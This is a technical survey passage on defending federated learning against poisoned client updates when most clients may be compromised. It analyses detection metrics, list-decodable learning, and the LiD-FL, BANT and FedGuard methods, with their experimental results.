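A server can calculate the distance between an update and the reference from their lengths and the angle between them. A separate distance test can still reject some combinations of length and angle that the other two tests accept, but it can't distinguish between updates that have the same length and angle. For example, with three parameters and r = (1, 0, 0), the updates (0.2, 0.6, 0), (0.2, −0.6, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.6) all have the same length, angle and distance, but they move the model in different directions.

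If a server uses m smooth metrics on a model with d parameters, the model can move in at least d − m independent directions without changing any metric to first order, even if the metrics measure different things. With six geometric metrics, ten class losses and 10,000 parameters, there are at least 9,984 such directions. A distance limit restricts how far an attacker can move along them, but the limit is the same for harmless and harmful directions.

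This count overstates the attacker's freedom, because many of these directions may have little effect on any prediction. An added metric is useful if it responds to changes the attack cannot avoid. BNGuard's statistics respond to training on digits, and per-class losses respond to an attack on one class. This is also the best argument for MESAS, since its metrics only have to conflict with a working backdoor, not cover every direction.

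Wang and colleagues suggest measuring similarity on a random subset of the parameters, which the server chooses after all the updates have arrived, and report that this is effective against Faker. It could expose an attack that hides large changes in a few parameters behind small changes elsewhere. But if the harmful change is spread evenly, a random tenth of the parameters contains about a tenth of the squared distance for both honest and malicious updates, so the relative scores barely change.

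Each new test also adds false rejections. If six independent tests each reject 5 per cent of honest updates, together they reject about 26 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent, each test could reject only about 0.85 per cent. In the two-parameter example, the radius of the geometric test would have to grow from 2.4 to 3.1 standard deviations, so an attack that the five new metrics don't detect could cause about a quarter more drift.

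## When most clients are compromised

Attackers who control at least half of the clients no longer need to make their updates resemble honest ones, because the malicious updates can form a convincing group by themselves.

### Why updates alone cannot identify the honest group

Suppose ten clients train a model to read handwritten digits. Five have correct labels. An attacker controls the other five, which have similar images with every label raised by one, so that a 3 is marked as a 4. Both groups follow the training procedure exactly. Their updates form two clusters of the same size and tightness, and each cluster leads to a model that is accurate on its own group's data. The server receives only the updates, so it cannot determine which labelling is right. Records from earlier rounds don't help, because both groups have behaved consistently from the start.

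Suppose half of the clients send M and the other half send −M. Either half could be the honest one, and the server receives the same values in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same result, z. Its error is |z − M| if the honest clients sent M and |z + M| if they sent −M. These errors add up to at least 2M, so at least one is M or more. A rule that chooses at random does no better, because its expected errors also add up to at least 2M. Since M can be arbitrarily large, no rule that uses only the updates can tolerate half of the clients being compromised. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same point about datasets in which half of the data is fake.

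A larger majority of attackers can form more false groups. At b = 0.9, they can form nine groups as large as the honest one, so a random choice among the ten picks the honest group one time in ten.

With trusted data, the server can tell honest clients from compromised ones. In the digit example, one correctly labelled image of a 3 is enough if each model classifies it in line with the labels it was trained on. A client that the server knows to be honest would also be enough.

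The argument concerns the worst case, and many real attackers are weaker. Clients that send independent random noise don't form a cluster, so a geometric rule may still find the honest group even if honest clients are the minority.

### When filtering restores an honest majority

A server with trusted data can try to remove enough bad updates for a robust rule to work on the rest. Let d be the share of bad updates that the filter removes and f the share of honest ones (in the discussion of Krum, f was a number of updates). Out of all the updates, b(1 − d) are then bad and remain, while (1 − b)(1 − f) are honest and remain. Honest updates are in the majority if

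b(1 − d) < (1 − b)(1 − f),

which is the same as

b < (1 − f) / ((1 − f) + (1 − d)).

The validation test in the earlier example with 100 clients caught 70 per cent of bad updates and rejected 15 per cent of honest ones. At these rates, it leaves an honest majority for any b below 0.85/1.15, or about 0.74.

The calculation treats d and f as fixed. This is reasonable for a test that compares each update with trusted data, but not for a geometric filter, which compares clients with one another. Once attackers form the largest cluster, a geometric filter starts to reject honest clients. Suppose that at b = 0.6 it removes 80 per cent of honest updates and 10 per cent of bad ones. Validation alone would leave a bad share of 35 per cent. If the server also requires updates to pass the geometric filter, and the two tests make independent errors, the bad share rises to 70 per cent, compared with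 60 per cent without any filter.

The order of the two steps therefore matters much more here than with an honest majority. Validation has to come first, and the geometric rule should run only on the updates that pass.

Some filters, such as the loss filter in RoFSL, always remove a fixed share t of the updates. If the filter is perfect and b is greater than t, everything it removes is bad. Bad updates then make up b − t of the original total, and the remaining updates make up 1 − t. A rule with a breakdown point of one half needs b − t to be less than half of 1 − t, so

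b < (1 + t)/2.

For t = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.75. Removing 80 per cent of the updates would raise it to 0.9, but the server would then discard four fifths of the honest updates whenever there was no attack.

Real filters remove some good updates along with the bad ones. Suppose a fraction b of all updates is bad, and the filter removes a fraction t of all updates, of which a share p is bad. Good updates are then a majority of those left if b < 1/2 + t(p − 1/2). At b = 0.6 and t = 0.5, more than 70 per cent of the removed updates must be bad. Removing updates at random would give 60 per cent on average, so the filter doesn't have to be much better than chance to restore a good majority on average.

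### Bad rounds and the limit on movement

A group that is a majority of clients on average may not be one in every round. The table shows the percentage of rounds with 20 randomly chosen clients that go wrong. The perfect filter removes ten updates, taking bad ones before any honest ones.

| b | More than half bad, no filter | Half or more bad, perfect filter | More than half bad, perfect filter |
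|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 75.5 | 12.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 95.2 | 41.6 | 23.8 |

These figures assume a very large population of clients. With 1,000 clients, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Mai and colleagues, the 1.7 per cent falls to the 1.6 per cent given earlier, and the 12.6 per cent to 12.3 per cent.

At b = 0.6, even a perfect filter leaves at least five bad updates among ten in about one round in eight. These rounds are unsafe because five bad updates are enough to move a geometric median arbitrarily far, although only one round in 20 has a strict majority of bad updates. At b = 0.7, still below the ceiling of 0.75, two rounds in five are unsafe.

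A server without a limit on movement can lose the whole model in one such round. Training for 1,500 rounds at b = 0.6 would include about 185 of them, so the server can't expect to avoid them. Colluding attackers can also behave honestly until the server picks enough of them. If they know the sample size, they can tell when this happens by counting how many of them were picked.

For this reason, Mai and colleagues clip the aggregate to a maximum length of 1, so the 185 bad rounds can move the model by at most 185 units in total. The other 1,315 rounds can make up for this if they move it by an average of more than 0.14 units in the opposite direction. Clipping also slows honest rounds, and Mai and colleagues count on server learning to offset that.

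Sampling more clients makes unsafe rounds rarer. With 100 clients per round and b = 0.6, a perfect filter that removes half of the updates leaves 25 or more bad ones among the remaining 50 in about one round in a thousand.

### A short list and a little verified data

Even when geometry cannot identify the correct model, it still narrows the candidates. In the digit example, the server could return one model for each of the two clusters and guarantee that one of them is right. Charikar and colleagues analyse this approach, known as list-decodable learning. An algorithm succeeds if it returns at most m answers and at least one is within a set error of the truth.

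The list can be short because the data has room for only about 1/(1 − b) clusters as large as the honest one, and a false cluster needs to be about that large to be a credible alternative. Bad data that is too similar to the good data to form a separate cluster can shift the answer only a little.

For estimating a mean, Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of this order is enough if the honest points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. One candidate on the list is then within a constant multiple of

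σ √(ln(2/(1 − b)) / (1 − b))

of the true mean. Leaving out the constant, this is 2.0σ at b = 0.6 and 5.5σ at b = 0.9. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, although in 10,000 dimensions a typical honest point lies 100σ from the mean.

To pick from the list, the server needs a few points known to be honest. Charikar and colleagues call this setting semi-verified learning, and they expect about log m verified points to be enough for m candidates. The number is small because the chance that a bad candidate beats the right one falls exponentially with the number of verified points. For example, suppose the right model classifies 90 per cent of examples correctly and every other candidate 10 per cent. By Hoeffding's inequality, 22 verified examples are enough to choose correctly among ten candidates with 99 per cent probability, and 29 are enough for 100 candidates.

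Using the verified data alone would be much less accurate. The average of 100 verified points in 10,000 dimensions is typically 10σ from the true mean. Choosing a candidate from the list with those same points could give an error of a constant times 2σ, even though 60 per cent of the data used to produce the list is fake.

This is the theoretical case for combining the two signals, using geometry to generate candidates and trusted data to choose between them. FLShield has a similar structure, because its validators test groups of similar updates.

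However, the theorem does not apply directly to federated learning. It needs at least d/(1 − b) points in d dimensions, which is 25,000 points for 10,000 parameters at b = 0.6, while a server gets only one update per client. It also requires the honest points to be independent draws from one distribution. Charikar and colleagues have a more general result that covers training classifiers, but they describe its bound as essentially vacuous for a simple linear classifier. The bound allows an excess loss on the order of 1/√(1 − b), which is at least 1, while guessing between two classes gives a loss of only 0.69.

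More recent theory reduces the error further. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, study honest points from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. They show that one candidate can be within any chosen distance ε of the true mean if the list has length

L = exp(O(ln²(1/(1 − b)) / ε²)).

They also prove that no method can work with a substantially shorter list. Choosing from the list takes on the order of (ln L)/ε² verified points, which again doesn't depend on the dimension. With all constants set to 1 and b = 0.6, an error of 0.5 requires about 29 candidates and 13 verified points, while an error of 0.25 requires about 700,000 candidates but only 215 verified points. The real constants could change these figures greatly, because one of them is in an exponent.

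The bottleneck in this theory is therefore untrusted data rather than verified data, because Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of untrusted points that grows exponentially with the length of the list.

### LiD-FL keeps several global models

Liu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *LiD-FL*, apply the idea of a list to federated training without giving the server any data. The server keeps q global models instead of one. Each round has these steps:

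1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random.
2. The client trains that model on its own data, and the server adds the result to the list as a new candidate.
3. The server sends all q + 1 models to all clients, and each client votes for the one with the lowest loss on its own validation data.
4. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

The list must have at least ⌊1/(1 − b)⌋ models, so the server needs an upper limit on b. With 35 clients and b = 0.6, 14 clients are honest and the minimum is two models. Suppose all 14 honest clients vote for the best of three candidates. The attackers have only 21 votes to split between the other two, so one of those gets at most 10 and drops out, and the best model survives. If the server kept only one model, the attackers could outvote the honest clients 21 to 14.

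Liu and colleagues prove that the best model on the list converges to within a fixed error of the optimum, assuming IID data and a strongly convex loss. Progress is slow because a round is guaranteed to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client. The chance of this is (1 − b)/q, where b is the fraction of clients that are compromised and q is the number of models on the list. That is 20 per cent when b = 0.6 and q = 2, and 4 per cent when b = 0.8 and q = 5.

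The proof also contains a mistake that affects the number of clients needed. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that enough honest clients vote for the best model, but omits a square in the exponent. Suppose b = 0.6, there are two models and 2,000 rounds, and each loss measurement is accurate with probability 0.99. A 95 per cent chance that no vote fails then requires 97 clients under the paper's formula and about 700 under the corrected one. With five models, the corrected number falls to about 50, because the attackers must spread their votes over more candidates.

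The experiments used 35 clients. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a convolutional network at b = 0.6 on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. The norm limit method limits the length of each update, then averages the updates.

| Rule | Gaussian noise | Label flipping | Small coordinated shifts | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 33 | 24 | 1 | 5 |
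| Coordinate-wise median | 34 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| Geometric median | 19 | 33 | 1 | 5 |
| Norm limit | 78 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| LiD-FL | 71 | 72 | 72 | 73 |

LiD-FL is the only method that works against all four attacks. The norm limit does better against noise, which confirms that an uncoordinated majority can be easy to resist. In these runs, the compromised clients voted for the model with the highest loss. When they instead voted at random among all models except the best, accuracy under small coordinated shifts fell to 60 per cent.

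The LiD-FL figures are for the best model on the final list, which Liu and colleagues chose by average accuracy on all clients' test data. A real server couldn't do this without trusted data, because it wouldn't know which clients' reports to believe. An honest client can still test the models on its own data and keep the best one, so a list may be enough if every client only needs a model for itself.

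Non-IID data would weaken the vote, because honest clients that hold data from different classes may prefer different models and split their votes among several candidates. Liu and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### BANT and the claim that one honest client is enough

BANT, by Molodtsov and colleagues, keeps a single model and uses validation data to set trust weights. In each round, the server does the following:

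1. For each client's gradient g_i, it computes the fall in validation loss, θ_i = L(w) − L(w − ηg_i), where η is the step size. It replaces negative values with zero.
2. It updates the client's weight to (1 − β) times the old weight plus β · θ_i/Σθ_j. If every θ is zero, each client gets β/n instead of the second term.
3. It adds up the gradients, multiplied by their weights, but leaves out any client whose gradient failed to lower the loss in this round.

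The server keeps part of each client's old weight because honest gradients are noisy and sometimes raise the loss. For example, five clients start with equal weights of 0.2, and β is 0.5. Client A lowers the loss by 0.3 and client B by 0.1, while the other three raise it. A's weight becomes 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.475, B's becomes 0.225, and the other three weights fall to 0.1 each. If A's gradient raises the loss in the next round, the server leaves it out but only halves A's weight, so A recovers quickly. An attacker with a good record also loses its weight only gradually, which is why step 3 is necessary.

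Molodtsov and colleagues state that BANT needs only one reliably honest client, not a majority. In their analysis, the server counts as a client, and its validation data represents that client's data. The server is assumed to be honest, so the condition holds even if every outside client is malicious. The claim is therefore that trusted data is enough to keep training under control, not that BANT can find one honest outside client among many attackers without such data.

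Their theorem limits the average squared gradient of the true loss over T rounds to

(4n/(βG)) · D/(ηT) + 6Cησ² + 3δ + 4ζ(N).

Here n is the number of clients, G is the number of honest clients, D is the gap between the starting validation loss and its minimum, C is the smoothness of the loss, and σ² is the noise in honest gradients. The last two terms are those given earlier, where δ is the difference between clients' data and ζ(N) is the error from having only N validation examples.

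The ratio n/G equals 1/(1 − b), so it is 2.5 at b = 0.6 and 10 at b = 0.9. Reducing the first term to a given level therefore takes four times as many rounds at b = 0.9 as at b = 0.6. This term vanishes with enough training, but the floor of 3δ + 4ζ(N) remains. The floor doesn't depend on b, so BANT's tolerance comes with the same floor even when nobody attacks.

The guarantees for robust aggregation have the opposite pattern. Their floor is 4κ times the disagreement between honest clients. Because κ is at least b/(1 − 2b), the floor starts near zero and grows without limit as b approaches one half. If δ is about as large as that disagreement and the validation set is large, the two floors are equal at b = 0.3. Geometric filtering can have the stronger guarantee below this point, and validation-based filtering can have the stronger one above it. Both floors are upper limits, so the method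 that performs better in a real system could change at a very different value of b.

The theorem for BANT also requires a convex validation loss, which neural networks don't have. Partly for this reason, Molodtsov and colleagues developed AutoBANT, the method described earlier that searches for the best combination of client weights. Its bound covers non-convex losses, has no factor of n/G and divides the noise term by G, but it adds an error for stopping the search early. A third method, SimBANT, weights clients by how well their models' outputs on the validation data match the correct labels or the outputs of a model trained on the server.

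### How BANT did against majorities

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a large convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, IID data and 500 validation images from the same dataset. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the column headings give the fraction of clients compromised. In the last column, attackers send the honest average multiplied by −0.5.

| Method | No attack | Label flipping, b = 0.5 | Random gradients, b = 0.5 | Sign flipping, b = 0.6 | Reversed average, b = 0.7 |
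|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| FLTrust | 76.7 | 69.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Zeno | 91.0 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| BANT | 86.4 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 72.5 |
| AutoBANT | 90.6 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| SimBANT | 90.9 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 82.7 | 62.3 |

The three new methods do far better than the older ones in every attack column. Zeno discarded only three of the ten updates, so it again ran outside its stated conditions. FLTrust's rule doesn't need an honest majority, and the method withstood a compromised majority in its developers' CIFAR-10 tests. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute its failure here to reliance on an honest majority, but the difference from the earlier result may come from the training setup, since FLTrust also scored more than 13 points below plain averaging without an attack.

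An attack by most clients can still be weak. If a fraction b of clients send −0.5 times the honest average, they reverse the overall average only when 0.5b > 1 − b, which means b must exceed two thirds. When three of the five hospitals in the heart-recording experiment used this attack (b = 0.6), the average therefore still pointed in the right direction, and plain averaging scored 0.952 out of 1 for detecting atrial fibrillation. With four attackers, plain averaging scored 0.197 and BANT scored 0.946.

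AutoBANT was less reliable on the heart recordings. When three of the five hospitals flipped their labels, it scored 0.790, compared with 0.956 for BANT. AutoBANT detected 96 per cent of the real cases but correctly classified only 65 per cent of the healthy recordings. Molodtsov and colleagues explain that its search always leaves attackers with small weights. On CIFAR-10, under small coordinated shifts, AutoBANT reached 88.2 per cent in the main comparison but 71.5 per cent in a later test with the same reported number of search steps.

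The experiments also covered uneven data, with α at 1 and 0.5. At 0.5, BANT's accuracy swung widely from round to round under attack, while AutoBANT and SimBANT peaked at 85 to 88 per cent. Final accuracy would be more informative, because a server that cannot measure accuracy reliably might fail to stop training at the peak. These splits are also less uneven than those in the RoFSL experiments, which used α = 0.1 and 0.3.

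### FedGuard and 90 per cent malicious clients

In *FedGuard*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) test a defence when nine out of ten clients are malicious. The defence uses membership inference, which guesses from a model's confidence whether an example was in its training data. The server gives every client the same few trusted images to train on, then treats a client's model as suspicious if it isn't confident about those images.

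Before training begins, the server prepares a detector:

1. It copies the trusted images many times over and trains 100 practice models on them. It trains some normally and applies known attacks to the others.
2. It picks one normal model as a reference. For each practice model, it measures how far the predicted probabilities differ from the reference, both over all classes and for the correct class alone.
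3. It trains a small classifier to separate normal from attacked models by these two numbers.

During federated training, clients mix the trusted images into their own data. The server computes the same two numbers for every client's model and averages the models that the classifier accepts. If the classifier rejects every model, the server uses the one closest to the reference overall.

The table shows accuracy in per cent when 27 of the 30 clients were malicious and the data was very uneven (α = 0.01). The attackers used seven methods at once. LFR here averages the updates that lower the validation loss most, and the server sets how many to discard.

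| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.0 | 56.1 | 0.3 |
| FLTrust | 27.4 | 46.6 | 0.3 |
| LFR | 9.6 | 9.8 | 86.7 |
| FedGuard | 92.9 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Plain average, no attack | 97.3 | 85.9 | 99.2 |

The trusted images made up 0.01 per cent of each dataset, or about seven images for MNIST, which has ten classes. FLTrust and LFR had the same amount of trusted data, much less than the 100 examples their developers used, so this was a hard test for them.

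The results are difficult to reconcile with the described setup. At α = 0.01, nearly all the images of a class usually go to one client, so three honest clients out of 30 should together hold about one digit's worth of the MNIST data. A more extreme test had eight clients, only one of them honest. Jiang and colleagues report that FedGuard never accepted a malicious client in ten rounds, yet the model reached 84.8 per cent accuracy. A model that recognised eight digits perfectly and never recognised the other two would reach only about 80 per cent. The honest client should have had most of the data for only one or two digits, and seven trusted images can hardly have supplied the rest. The paper doesn't explain this, and the data may have been split differently from the description.

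The attacks were also weaker than one would expect from the number of attackers. On MNIST, the coordinate-wise median still reached 64 per cent with 27 of 30 clients malicious, which would be impossible if those clients had coordinated well. Some attacks only halved a model's parameters or added modest noise, and the seven attack types had no common direction.

None of the attackers tried to deceive the detector, although the server had sent them the seven images it would use to test their models. An attacker could train faithfully on those images and send a model that is harmful on everything else. It could also build its own copy of the detector to check the result. The practice models represent known attacks, so the tests don't show how well FedGuard would recognise a new attack.

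### What clients still add

If the server trusts only its validation data, it could ignore the clients and train on that data alone. Using the clients is worth the risk because checking a model takes much less data than learning one. In the semi-verified setting, the learner needs the verified examples only to choose between candidates, and most of the information in those candidates comes from the untrusted data.

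RoFSL provides the clearest evidence that honest clients still help when they are in the minority. Its best results at b = 0.6 were far above the 22 per cent accuracy from training on the server's data alone, and the honest 40 per cent of clients must have contributed most of this difference. Neither Molodtsov and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report such a baseline, so their results don't show how much the clients added.

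When most clients are compromised, the server can safely use their updates only for what it can check against trusted data. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, the validation data measures only the first parameter. Suppose that 60 per cent of clients are compromised and send (1, 1), while the honest ones send updates around (1, 0). Every update passes validation, and the plain average is about (1, 0.6). The geometric median is exactly (1, 1), because more than half of the updates are at that point. A robust rule is worse than the average here because it gives the compromised majority full control over everything that validation cannot measure.

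Using client updates can also produce a worse model than training on the server's data alone. At b = 0.6, every version of RoFSL without server learning did worse on CIFAR-10 than the server could have done alone. An operator who suspects that most clients are compromised can train a model on only the trusted data and compare it with the federated model on trusted examples that neither has used. If the federated model isn't clearly better, the clients aren't adding enough to justify the risk.
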